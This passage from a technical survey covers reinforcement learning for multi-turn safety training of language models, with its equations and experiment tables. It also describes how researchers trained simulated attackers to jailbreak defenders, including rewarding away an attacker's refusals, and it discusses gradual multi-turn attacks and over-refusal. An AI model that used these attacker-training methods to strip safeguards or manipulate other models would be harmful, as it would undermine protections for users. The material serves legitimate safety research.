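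| Pass rate | Uninformative groups, $K=4$ | $K=8$ | $K=16$ | Attempts until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 3 |
| 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 10 |
| 98% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 72.4% | 50 |

Safety training therefore provides less signal as the policy improves. A policy that fails one conversation in 50 still needs work, but in 85% of its groups of eight, every conversation succeeds and the group provides no signal. In Zhao and colleagues' customer-service training, which also used groups of eight, 39% of groups were uninformative for the 8-billion-parameter agent and 31% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Groups in which every conversation failed became rarer during training, while groups in which every conversation succeeded became more common.

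Larger groups help, but they use conversations that could have gone to other seeds. The alternative is to choose seeds that the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates groups for more prompts than it needs and discards those whose scores are all equal. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead predicts each prompt's pass rate beforehand, to avoid generating groups that would be discarded. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops groups partway through if they seem likely to finish with equal scores. This could suit long conversations, where stopping early saves the most computation.

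These methods come mainly from tasks with checkable answers, and it is not settled which works best. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* shows that which method appears best can change with the learning rate and with how the trainer divides attempts between more prompts and larger groups.

Seed selection also carries a risk specific to safety. A selector may drop harmless seeds that the policy always answers helpfully, because they look uninformative. If the policy later starts to over-refuse, training no longer includes the conversations that would reveal the problem. A developer can guard against this by still sampling some of these seeds.

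If the policy always fails a seed, selection has no good conversation to reinforce, and the policy needs a better starting point. When Hu and colleagues left out their initial training on safe dialogues, the smaller model's multi-turn safety score fell from about 55 to 24 out of 100. An attacker that is too weak causes the opposite problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated if both models started untrained, so they train the attacker first.

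Graded scores make exact ties rarer, but near-ties cause another problem. Suppose four conversations score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. The policy would then learn from a difference that may be noise in the judge's scores. Hu and colleagues avoid this by skipping the division.

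### When the simulated user malfunctions

A faulty user message can make a conversation's score meaningless even if the policy responds sensibly. Gul, Laban and colleagues measured how often this happens on 2,000 ordinary chatbot tasks in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (2026). Their quality check fails a conversation if the simulator copies its task description or an earlier message word for word, or starts writing as the assistant. A program detects the copying, and a language model detects the change of role. They also measured how much of the task the simulator conveyed and how often it ended the conversation with the required marker.

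| Simulated user | Passed quality check | Task conveyed | Used end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 99.3% | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 98.9% | 85.1% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 59.2% | 76.9% | 48.5% |
| UserLM-8B, trained to imitate users | 47.6% | 64.2% | 37.5% |
| UserLM-2.0, also trained with rewards | 89.8% | 88.0% | 82.8% |
| Real users | 87.9% | 96.0% | not applicable |

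Large prompted models rarely confuse their role but often fail to end the conversation, while UserLM-8B has trouble with all three. About 12% of real conversations also fail the quality check, so some failures are probably false alarms.

None of these tasks asked the simulator to attack, and a simulator with safety training may refuse to do so. When Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-9B to attack GPT-4.1 in a single message, it succeeded on none of the goals from one benchmark and 0.5% from another. They then trained it with a reward that included a score for its private reasoning, which dropped to zero if the reasoning contained a refusal. The self-censorship faded after about ten training steps, and the trained attacker succeeded on 79% and 71% of the goals from the two benchmarks. Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker, since a version of Llama-3.1-8B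 with its refusals removed succeeded at most 14% of the time. If a simulator's refusal goes undetected, the policy receives a high safety score for resisting an attack that never took place, which does more harm than a wasted conversation.

A simulator may also slip into answering as the assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this common in multi-turn training, where the attacker would start writing the harmful content itself. They score an attacker's message zero if it contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists. This rule is easy to apply, but it can penalize realistic messages, since a real user might paste in a list or some code.

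If the simulator reveals its whole goal in the first message, the conversation is little more than a single-turn test. Gul and colleagues found that two prompted models disclosed 70% to 77% of the task in their opening message, while real users disclosed 56%. During training, Gul and colleagues give the simulator a vaguer description of the task than the judge has, so the simulator scores poorly if it just paraphrases its description. *MIMESIS* trains its simulator to act out difficult behaviour, such as withholding a preference, and halves the reward if the simulator describes the behaviour instead.

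Drifting off task makes it easier for a simulated attacker to get an answer, because the policy will readily answer a question that is no longer harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues multiply the rest of a message's score by how faithful the message is to the attacker's goal, so a fluent but irrelevant message scores almost zero. In customer service, a simulated user can also derail a task by making up a booking number, and Zhao and colleagues instruct theirs to say it does not have a detail if its brief does not include it.

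A turn cap ends the conversation if the simulator never does. Detecting simulators that stop too soon requires a judge to check whether the user has conveyed everything. Gul and colleagues add 0.2 to the reward for ending at the right time, subtract 0.2 for ending early, and add nothing if the simulator never ends the conversation. Without this term, their simulator used the end marker in only 33% of conversations.

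Most of these checks are used to train the simulator. A developer with a frozen simulator can still run them on each conversation and remove the conversations that fail before computing the group average. Giving those conversations a return of zero instead would penalise the policy for the simulated user's mistake.

### How far the conversations remain on-policy

Bullwinkel and colleagues take two gradient steps on each batch of conversations, so the second step uses text from a slightly older policy. The usual correction is an importance ratio, which compares a token's probability under the current weights with its probability when the policy wrote it:

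$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}.$$

The trainer then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clipping holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and Bullwinkel and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote it and now has 0.26, so the ratio is 1.3. If the advantage is positive, the clipped value of 1.2 applies. That value is constant, so this token stops pushing its own probability up. If the advantage is negative, the unclipped term applies and the update can still push the probability back down.

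This corrects each token given its history, but not how often that history would occur. Correcting that too would require multiplying the ratios of all the policy's earlier tokens. The user's probabilities cancel out if the simulator has not changed. But the product quickly becomes unstable. A ratio of 1.001 per token, for example, multiplies to about 4.5 over five replies of 300 tokens each. Trainers therefore usually accept the smaller per-token correction. The user's messages are also still responses to what the older policy wrote, so some of the covariate shift from stored transcripts remains, on a small scale.

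The number of updates per batch determines how much this matters. Hu and colleagues use a batch size of 64 and a mini-batch size of 2. If both figures count seeds, the policy changes up to 32 times before it generates new conversations. Their published loss has a KL penalty but no ratios or clipping.

Reusing seeds avoids this problem. Shen and colleagues describe a method that stores informative prompts and has the current policy answer them again, which keeps the importance ratio valid. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) also stores old answers. If every new attempt at a problem fails, it replaces one of them with an earlier correct answer. This makes the group informative by adding text that the current policy did not write.

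Asynchronous generation also makes conversations stale. Each conversation alternates between two models, and the slowest in a batch may take much longer than the rest. An asynchronous trainer updates the policy on finished conversations without waiting for the rest, so a long conversation may begin under one version of the weights and end under another. The ratios still apply if the program saved each token's probability when the policy generated it, but they become less reliable as the versions differ more. Developers can discard conversations older than a set age, but this tends to remove the longest ones, which have the most room for a gradual attack.

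## Learning from pairs of conversations

GRPO needs a score for every conversation, and it raises or lowers the probability of all the replies in a conversation together. Training can instead use pairs of conversations, since it is often easier to judge which of two went better than to score either one. If the two share a history up to some turn, the difference in how they end is also evidence about the replies where they first differ.

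### When the better reply leads to a worse conversation

DPO already learns from pairs, but a standard DPO label depends only on how two replies to the same history compare at that moment. A chatbot that asks for details before answering would probably lose such a comparison, even if its conversation went better.

What matters is the return a reply leads to on average. For a policy $\pi$, write

$$Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \mid \text{history } h,\ \text{reply } a,\ \text{then } \pi \text{ to the end}\right].$$

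This value depends on how the policy behaves later in the conversation. Suppose the user in the doctor's-note conversation wants a forgery. Early in training, the policy fills in whatever the user asks for, and 60% of the conversations that include the blank template end in a forged note. Later in training, the policy has learned to refuse the final request, and only 5% of them do. The template is now a much better reply, even though its wording and the conversation history are the same, so a label from before training would be out of date.

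Lang and colleagues also raise this problem and a second one. Two replies to the same history share all the earlier turns, so comparing them cannot show that the policy should have handled the conversation differently from the start.

### Comparing complete conversations

To avoid both problems, Lang and colleagues compare finished conversations that share only their starting context. They train a preference model that reads two of these conversations and predicts the probability that one is better than the other. They do not convert these preferences into a reward, because a reward puts all conversations on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, a reward model has to rank A above C, but a judge may still usually prefer C to A.

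Without a scale there is no highest score to aim for. The goal is instead a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two policies compete for the judge's preference. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), approaches it by having the policy compete with itself. The update from iteration $k$ to $k+1$ is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\, \pi_k(a \mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta Q_k(h,a)},$$

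where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method holds the policy to the frozen reference copy. $Q_k(h,a)$ is the chance that a conversation continuing from reply $a$ beats another conversation by the current policy, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference. The competing conversation begins at the opening, not at $h$. A reply therefore scores well only if it leads to a better conversation than the policy usually manages by any route.

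Lang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with this penalty included. After $k$ updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{32\,T B^2}{\alpha^2 (k+1)},$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $B$ limits the size of the $Q$ values. Halving the bound takes about twice as many updates. The proof assumes exact values and a separate entry for every possible history, which no language model can have. The version they ran estimates the values with a second network and drops the term that keeps successive policies close together, so the theorem motivates the method without guaranteeing its results.

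In the main MTPO experiment, a model plays a teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student. The student may prefer discussion, lectures or practical work, and the teacher has to find out which. Gemini Ultra wrote the original dialogues, supplied the preferences and judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison between methods. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, ordinary reinforcement learning did better when it rewarded whole conversations than when it rewarded single turns, winning 82% of comparisons. A variant of MTPO that competes against a mixture of the current policy and the reference then beat the whole-conversation method 86% of the time. With a 770-million-parameter teacher, the figures were 55% and 71%, so most of the smaller model's gain came from learning from preferences without a numerical reward.

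One baseline built each pair from two replies to the same history, continued both conversations to the end and labelled the replies by which conversation ended better. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations still beat this baseline in 59% of comparisons, this time with a smaller model as judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that such labels become biased as the policy changes, because they are based on how an earlier version would have continued the conversation.

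In a second task, a model sells cars and the sale price is the reward. Training on preferences between conversations gave an average reward of 57.1, close to the 58.4 from training on the price itself. Both tasks used small, older models.

### Returning to a shared history

Gao and colleagues keep the idea of continuing two replies to the end, but generate the continuations again with the current policy at every iteration. Their method, REFUEL (from "regressing the relative future"), also does without a second network for estimating values. The derivation starts from a policy that should choose high-value replies without moving far from the current one:

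$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q^{\pi_k}(h,a)\right] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid h)\big).$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid h)\, e^{\eta Q^{\pi_k}(h,a)}}{Z(h)}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, which is out of the question. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

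$$Q^{\pi_k}(h,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a \mid h)}{\pi_k(a \mid h)} + \log Z(h)\right),$$

and $Z(h)$ depends only on the history. A second reply $a'$ to the same history has the same constant, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

$$Q^{\pi_k}(h,a) - Q^{\pi_k}(h,a') = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a \mid h)}{\pi_k(a \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a' \mid h)}{\pi_k(a' \mid h)}\right).$$

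The trainer can compute the right-hand side for any candidate policy, but does not know the values on the left. It estimates them by finishing both conversations with the current policy and the simulated user, which gives returns $R$ and $R'$. By the definition of $Q$, the average of $R$ over many continuations is $Q^{\pi_k}(h,a)$, and likewise for $R'$. Their difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in value. Writing $\Delta_\theta$ for the right-hand side with the policy in training in place of $\pi_{k+1}$, the loss for one pair is

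$$\big(\Delta_\theta - (R - R')\big)^2.$$

A single continuation may be lucky or unlucky, but this does not shift the target. For a given pair of replies, the average loss equals

$$\big(\Delta_\theta - (Q^{\pi_k}(h,a) - Q^{\pi_k}(h,a'))\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R - R'),$$

and the variance does not depend on the weights. Noise makes learning slower without changing the best answer.

In the doctor's-note conversation, let $a$ be the blank template and $a'$ a reply that asks what the template is for. Suppose that after the template, half the conversations end harmlessly with a return of 0.9 and half end in a forgery with a return of 0.3, while asking always leads to a return of 0.8. The return for $a$ minus the return for $a'$ is then either +0.1 or −0.5 in any one pair, and −0.2 on average. With $\eta = 1$, the loss is smallest when the odds of giving the template rather than asking fall to $e^{-0.2}$,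 or about 82%, of their previous value.

This loss uses the size of the difference between two conversations' returns, whereas DPO uses only which return is higher. Two conversations with returns of 0.80 and 0.81 produce almost no change under this loss, but DPO would treat them the same as a pair with returns of 0.1 and 0.9.

In each iteration, Gao and colleagues take a prompt, choose a conversation length of one to five turns and pick one of those turns at random. The current policy completes the conversation with a simulated user, then goes back to the chosen turn, writes a different reply and continues to the end again. Going back only requires feeding the partial transcript to both models. A human user could not react independently to the same conversation twice.

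They also prove a guarantee. After $K$ iterations, at least one of the policies falls short of a comparison policy by no more than the order of

$$T\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}} + T\sqrt{C_s C_y\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average squared error in fitting the differences in value. $C_s$ and $C_y$ measure how much more often the comparison policy reaches a history, or gives a reply, than the policies in training do. If training never produces some kind of good reply, these numbers are infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound. For example, if a policy never asks what the template is for, no pair will contain that question, so training on comparisons cannot teach the policy that asking works better.

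### Whose history, and which turns

Gao and colleagues' main experiment separates the effect of who writes the history from the effect of which turns the trainer optimises, two choices that their method combines. The policy is Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.1-70B plays the user. The opening prompts come from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks and general instructions, and a reward model scores each finished conversation. Each trained policy is then tested in five-turn conversations from 500 prompts. GPT-4 compares these with conversations by the original Llama-3-8B, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

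REBEL, an earlier method for single replies, is the closest comparison to REFUEL because it uses the same squared loss. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Method | History | Turns optimised | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, stored replies | Stored | Last | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.72 |
| REBEL | Stored | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.52 |
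| REBEL | Own | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.24 |
| REBEL | Stored | All | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.18 |
| REFUEL | Own | All | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.64 |

Training entirely on stored text made the policy slightly worse than the original. Training on fresh replies to stored histories raised the average to 51.52%. From there, switching to the policy's own histories added 2.7 points, optimising all turns also added 2.7, and doing both added 5.1 points. The two changes seem to help roughly independently.

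With 500 prompts, sampling error is about two points at each turn, so the smaller differences would be weak evidence by themselves, but the same pattern appears with two other algorithms. Using the policy's own histories raised DPO's average from 51.6% to 53.7%, and optimising all turns raised it to 52.7%. For RLOO, which compares each sampled reply with the others, own histories raised the average from 44.3% to 48.0%, and optimising all turns raised it to 50.2%. Gao and colleagues emphasise the policy's own histories, but these figures do not show that they matter more than optimising every turn, which helped as much with REBEL and more with RLOO.

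REFUEL won fewer first turns than REBEL trained on last replies to stored histories (55.2% against 60.0%). One possible reason is that REFUEL rewards an opening reply for the conversation it leads to, even if another reply would look better immediately. Llama-3.1-70B won 70.4% of first turns and averaged 61.2%, higher than REFUEL. The smaller model trained with REFUEL did better only at the fourth and fifth turns. A weaker first turn matters for safety because many harmful requests arrive in a single message.

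The experiment may also overstate the benefit of using the model's own histories. Those histories contained messages from the same Llama simulator that played the user in the test, while the stored histories came from the dataset. Part of the gain could therefore come from practice with that simulator.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem by using scripted users whose questions come from recorded dialogues. With REBEL and last-turn training, using the policy's own histories instead of stored ones raised the win rate from 79.6% to 80.2% on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and from 70.4% to 73.4% on UltraInteract. REFUEL reached 82.8% and 79.6% respectively. Optimising all turns from stored histories did much worse on UltraInteract, at 34.4%, for unclear reasons. In this experiment, the policy's own histories seem to matter most when the trainer optimises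 every turn. Both experiments measured general dialogue quality, so they give little direct evidence about resistance to a user with a harmful aim.

### Bringing the loss to safety

*MTSA* applies the same loss to safety, with a red-team model as the user. The attacker starts as Zephyr-7B-beta, fine-tuned on example attacks in which it plans privately before each message. In each of three training iterations, the trainer draws 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, has the two models talk for up to five rounds, and builds pairs from the results. The defender learns by regressing on differences in final reward, with a reward model that balances safety and helpfulness. The attacker learns from its own pairs with DPO, so the defender faces a stronger opponent in the next iteration.

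The first iteration is only partly on-policy. An untrained defender rarely replies safely once an attack is under way, so sampling it twice would often produce two unsafe replies. Instead, the trainer rewrites the harmful replies using a safety prompt and continues the conversations from the rewritten replies. In later iterations, the defender generates the alternative replies itself.

Rewriting a reply does not invalidate the equation for the difference in value, which holds for any two replies that the policy could give, whoever wrote them, provided that the current policy finishes both conversations. A rewritten reply can also supply good behaviour that the policy is unlikely to find on its own. However, Gao and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that both replies come from the current policy.

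The trainer in *MTSA* makes a less visible change that may matter more. It samples several continuations and keeps those with the highest and lowest rewards. This would be harmless if training used only which reply scored higher, but the regression also uses the size of the gap, which picking extremes exaggerates. If three equally good replies receive scores that differ only through normally distributed noise, the highest score exceeds the lowest by about 1.7 standard deviations on average, even though the true difference is zero. Selecting pairs this way therefore makes the estimate biased.

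The table compares each defender before training and after the third iteration.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B before | After | Llama-2-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, trained red-team model | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| Unsafe results, BeaverTails (single questions) | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| Unsafe results, CoSafe (multi-turn) | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
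| MT-Bench, general ability | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| AlpacaEval, general ability | 78.4 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 70.2 |
| XSTest, false refusals | 0.283 | 0.231 | 0.340 | 0.252 |

Both defenders became much safer with little loss of general ability. MART, an earlier method that also alternates between attacker and defender but trains on single exchanges, left Zephyr with an attack success rate of 48.5% and an MT-Bench score of 6.46. The attack comparison favours *MTSA* because its defender was trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. CoSafe is a fairer test, and MART's 26.8% there was still well above *MTSA*'s 18.8% in the table.

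The success rates of two multi-turn attack methods from outside the training loop also fell against Zephyr, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. This suggests that the defender learned to resist more than the opponent it was trained against. The test goals came from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests that also supplied 317 of the training goals, so some goals may have appeared in both training and testing.

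The attack success rates also depend on a strict definition of success. GPT-4o graded replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Under the grading instructions, a reply that contains explicitly prohibited content but does not fully meet the request scores 4, so it counts as a successful defence. Many developers would call it a failure.

The evidence on over-refusal conflicts. False refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, fell for both models, but the discussion of results in *MTSA* reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. The two figures may come from different sets of harmless prompts, but they don't support a safe conclusion that over-refusal fell. XSTest also uses single prompts, so it doesn't test whether the defender has become more likely to refuse in long, harmless conversations.

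On Zephyr, the future-reward loss gave higher win rates for safety and helpfulness than imitation or DPO. The full method works on two older 7-billion-parameter models. However, no experiment kept the loss fixed and replaced the live conversation histories with stored ones, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the live conversations.

### Whole dialogues or single turns

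The simplest way to extend DPO to conversations is to take a good dialogue and a bad one and sum the log-probability ratios over all the policy's replies. DPO's derivation does not carry over directly, because it relies on the two replies having the same history and therefore the same normalising constant, which cancels. Two complete dialogues have different histories after their first replies, and the constants for those histories do not cancel.

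Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty so that it limits how often the policy reaches each combination of history and reply. This leaves one constant for every turn of every dialogue. A longer dialogue still contains more copies of it, so they also normalise by length. In the resulting loss, DMPO, the reply at turn $t$ of $T$, counting from zero, has the weight

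$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Early replies count most. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five replies, the first has a weight of 1 and the last only 0.16. That may suit a shopping task in which an early mistake ruins everything that follows. It is less obviously right for a gradual attack, where the most harmful reply tends to come late.

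Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on simulated shopping, science and household tasks, with expert attempts as the preferred examples and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. After they filtered out rejected attempts with repeated or meaningless actions, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar science tasks, against 0.685 for DPO on whole attempts. On shopping, the scores were almost equal, at 0.701 for DMPO and 0.698 for DPO. DMPO also worked better than DPO with long, low-quality rejected attempts. They describe the loss as a good approximation, because no loss can optimise the original objective exactly in every changing environment.

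Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object in *SDPO* that DMPO applies the discount twice and that its length normalisation has no rigorous justification. They also raise two practical objections to any method that compares whole dialogues. A losing dialogue usually contains some good replies, and training makes those less likely too. The winning dialogue may have won because the other speaker happened to be more cooperative.

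Their alternative begins with a failed dialogue. GPT-4o finds a turn where the policy could have done better, and the policy generates five continuations from the history before that turn. If the best continuation beats the original, GPT-4o selects the stretch of replies that made the difference, and the trainer pairs it with an equally long stretch from the failed dialogue. The constants in their derivation cancel because the two stretches are the same length.

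Ma and colleagues tested this on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations such as negotiations, in which each speaker has a private goal. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores, out of 10, for achieving its goals when it talked to a copy of itself or to GPT-4o.

| Replies trained in each pair | With a copy of itself | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of GPT-4-turbo only) | 7.81 | 7.53 |
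| First differing reply | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Three replies | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| Five replies | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Stretch chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| Whole dialogues, DPO loss | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| Whole dialogues, DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 |

Training on short stretches of dialogue worked best. The whole-dialogue methods did worse even though their preferred dialogues scored higher than the continuations from a shared history, which supports the argument about noise. The differences are small, though, and come from a single test run. When the preferred stretch was shorter than the rejected one, training collapsed in both cases tested.

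The poor result for the first differing reply doesn't necessarily apply to REFUEL, which also updates only the reply where two conversations diverge. Ma and colleagues had a fixed set of 1,019 pairs, each starting at one suspected mistake. With so few pairs, it helps to learn from several replies in each. REFUEL generates new pairs at every iteration and spreads them over all the turns, so later replies get their own comparisons.

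They also compared different writers for the preferred examples. Continuations written by GPT-4-turbo scored higher than the policy's own, but training on them gave a goal score of 8.11, against 8.42 for training on the policy's own successes with the same conversation partner. The policy assigned the GPT-4-turbo replies a much lower probability than the rejected ones, which may have made the pairs harder to learn from. This is a reason to limit rewriting to the start of training, as in *MTSA*, and to let the policy supply its own alternatives once it can.

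*MUSE* (2025) makes all its pairs by rewriting replies. It searches possible attack conversations for replies in which the model gave in to an attack, and for earlier replies that often led to unsafe ones. The model reflects on each of these replies and writes a safer version, which becomes the preferred reply in the pair. The search uses later turns to choose which replies to rewrite, but *MUSE* doesn't continue the conversation from the rewrite. A rewrite that looks safe but makes the next request harder to refuse would therefore still be preferred.

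*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) directly compares whole-dialogue pairs with single-turn pairs. The tasks are word and reference games, such as describing a word without using certain related words, and a program checks who succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B first learned to imitate successful games, then trained with DPO on stored games from many models. Each whole-dialogue pair matched a successful game with a failed one from the same starting point, while each single-turn pair matched two replies to the same history. The scores, out of 100, combine how often the model followed the rules with how well it played.

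| Training | Games seen in training | New games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| Imitation, then whole-dialogue pairs | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| Imitation, then single-turn pairs | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| GRPO on live games | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| Imitation, then GRPO on live games | 24.3 | 31.8 |

Training on single-turn pairs worked slightly better than training on whole-dialogue pairs, on both new and familiar games, and again with a 70-billion-parameter model. But there were about 88,000 single-turn pairs and only 10,000 whole-dialogue pairs, so the advantage may come from the amount of data. Both kinds of pair made the model worse than imitation alone. Training on live games with GRPO gave the best results on new games, while imitation was still far better on familiar ones. Horst and colleagues did not try pairs from live games, so we can't tell from their results which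 effects come from using pairs and which from using stored conversations.

They also point out a weakness in their single-turn pairs, which count every reply in a successful game as good. A player may give a misleading clue, correct it on the next turn and still win. The misleading clue then becomes a preferred example, even though the game succeeded because of the correction.

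## Scoring a conversation and crediting its turns

A judge can score a whole conversation, but the update changes the probabilities of individual replies. The trainer therefore has to decide which replies deserve credit for the score, a problem called credit assignment. A poor decision can reinforce a bad reply, like the misleading clue in *Playpen* that shared the credit for a game won through the player's correction.

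### Four conversations scored several ways

Suppose the policy holds four conversations from the same seed, with four replies in each, and a judge marks every reply as safe (1) or unsafe (0).

| Conversation | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A could be the doctor's-note conversation, where three acceptable replies lead to a forgery. C gives in at the second reply and never recovers.

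If the return is the sum of the scores, the group average is 3 and A's advantage is 0, so GRPO gets no training signal from A and does not penalize its failure at the decisive turn. If the return is only the last reply's score, the average is 0.5 and A's advantage is −0.5.

A's advantage of zero is partly a coincidence of the scores in this group. If A had ended safely, its sum would have been 4 and its advantage 0.75, so over many groups training on sums would still favour the safe ending. With last-reply scores, a safe ending would have moved A's advantage from −0.5 to 0.25, also a rise of 0.75. But C's repeated failures spread the sums further apart than the last-reply scores. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the safe ending raises A's advantage by 0.58 with sums and 1.58 with last-reply scores.

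Sums and last-reply scores also reward different behavior. A sum counts unsafe replies, so C is three times as bad as A. A last-reply score ignores everything earlier, so a conversation marked 1, 0, 0, 1 would get the maximum score even though the user already has the harmful text.

The trainer also has to choose which replies receive the advantage. The next table shows the advantages in A and C before any division by the standard deviation. When replies have separate scores, the baseline is the group's average score for the same turn.

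| Credit scheme | A, replies 1 to 4 | C, replies 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, shared by all replies | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2, −2, −2, −2 |
| Last score, shared by all replies | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Last score, last reply only | none, none, none, −0.5 | none, none, none, −0.5 |
| Each reply's own score | 0, 0.25, 0.25, −0.5 | 0, −0.75, −0.75, −0.5 |
| Scores from each reply onwards | 0, 0, −0.25, −0.5 | −2, −2, −1.25, −0.5 |

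By default, GRPO gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage. This needs no extra conversations, and with enough data it pushes the policy towards higher returns on average. The drawback is variance. For example, C's first reply was safe but gets the same −2 as the replies that failed.

Crediting only the last reply removes this noise, but it leaves the earlier replies untrained. The policy can learn to refuse the final request for a forged note, but it gets no direct signal that handing over a blank template earlier was a mistake.

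Scoring each reply by itself pinpoints A's failure and has low variance, because nothing that happens later affects the score. But it is a biased measure of the whole conversation, because the blank template earns credit for being harmless even though it set up the forgery. Crediting each reply with its own score plus all later scores removes that bias but brings back the noise from later turns. Both schemes need 16 verdicts from the judge in this example, while last-reply scoring needs four.

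### Separating a reply from its circumstances

Replies at the same turn in different conversations may face very different situations. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, make the problem precise for agents that use tools over many turns. Let $V(h)$ be the average return from history $h$ before the policy answers, $Q(h,a)$ the average return after reply $a$, and $\mu$ the average return over all conversations from the seed. Then

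$$R - \mu = \underbrace{R - Q(h,a)}_{\text{later luck}} + \underbrace{Q(h,a) - V(h)}_{\text{the reply's contribution}} + \underbrace{V(h) - \mu}_{\text{inherited situation}}.$$

Suppose the policy has already made a concession, and only 20% of conversations from that point end safely ($V(h)=0.20$), compared with 50% overall ($\mu=0.50$). Its next reply raises the chance of a safe ending to 35%. The reply contributes +0.15, but the poor starting point contributes −0.30, so the reply gets a negative advantage on average even though it helped. In a group of $G$ conversations, the starting point biases the advantage by $\frac{G-1}{G}(V(h)-\mu)$, which is −0.225 here for a group of four.

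This bias does limited damage because the inherited term is the same for every reply the policy could have given at that point. A worse reply would get an even lower advantage, and since the probabilities have to add up to one, the better reply still gains on average. The inherited term mostly adds variance, so the trainer needs more conversations to average it out.

One way to reduce the variance is to train a critic, a second network that predicts $V(h)$. Suppose the critic predicts A's chance of ending safely as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 before its four replies. Crediting each reply with the change in the prediction gives +0.1, +0.1, 0 and −0.7, which puts nearly all the blame on the last reply. These values have low variance, but the critic's errors can bias them. Subtracting each prediction from the actual outcome instead gives −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.7. Errors in the critic then add noise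 without biasing the average update, but the earlier replies again share the blame. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, uses a setting $\lambda$ to move between these two extremes.

*CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the critic make one prediction before each complete reply, rather than one for each token as in PPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 78.1 with CAPO, 70.2 with PPO and 65.8 with GRPO. CAPO also changes the clipping rule, but switching only the critic's estimates from tokens to replies raised the score from 71.9 to 78.1.

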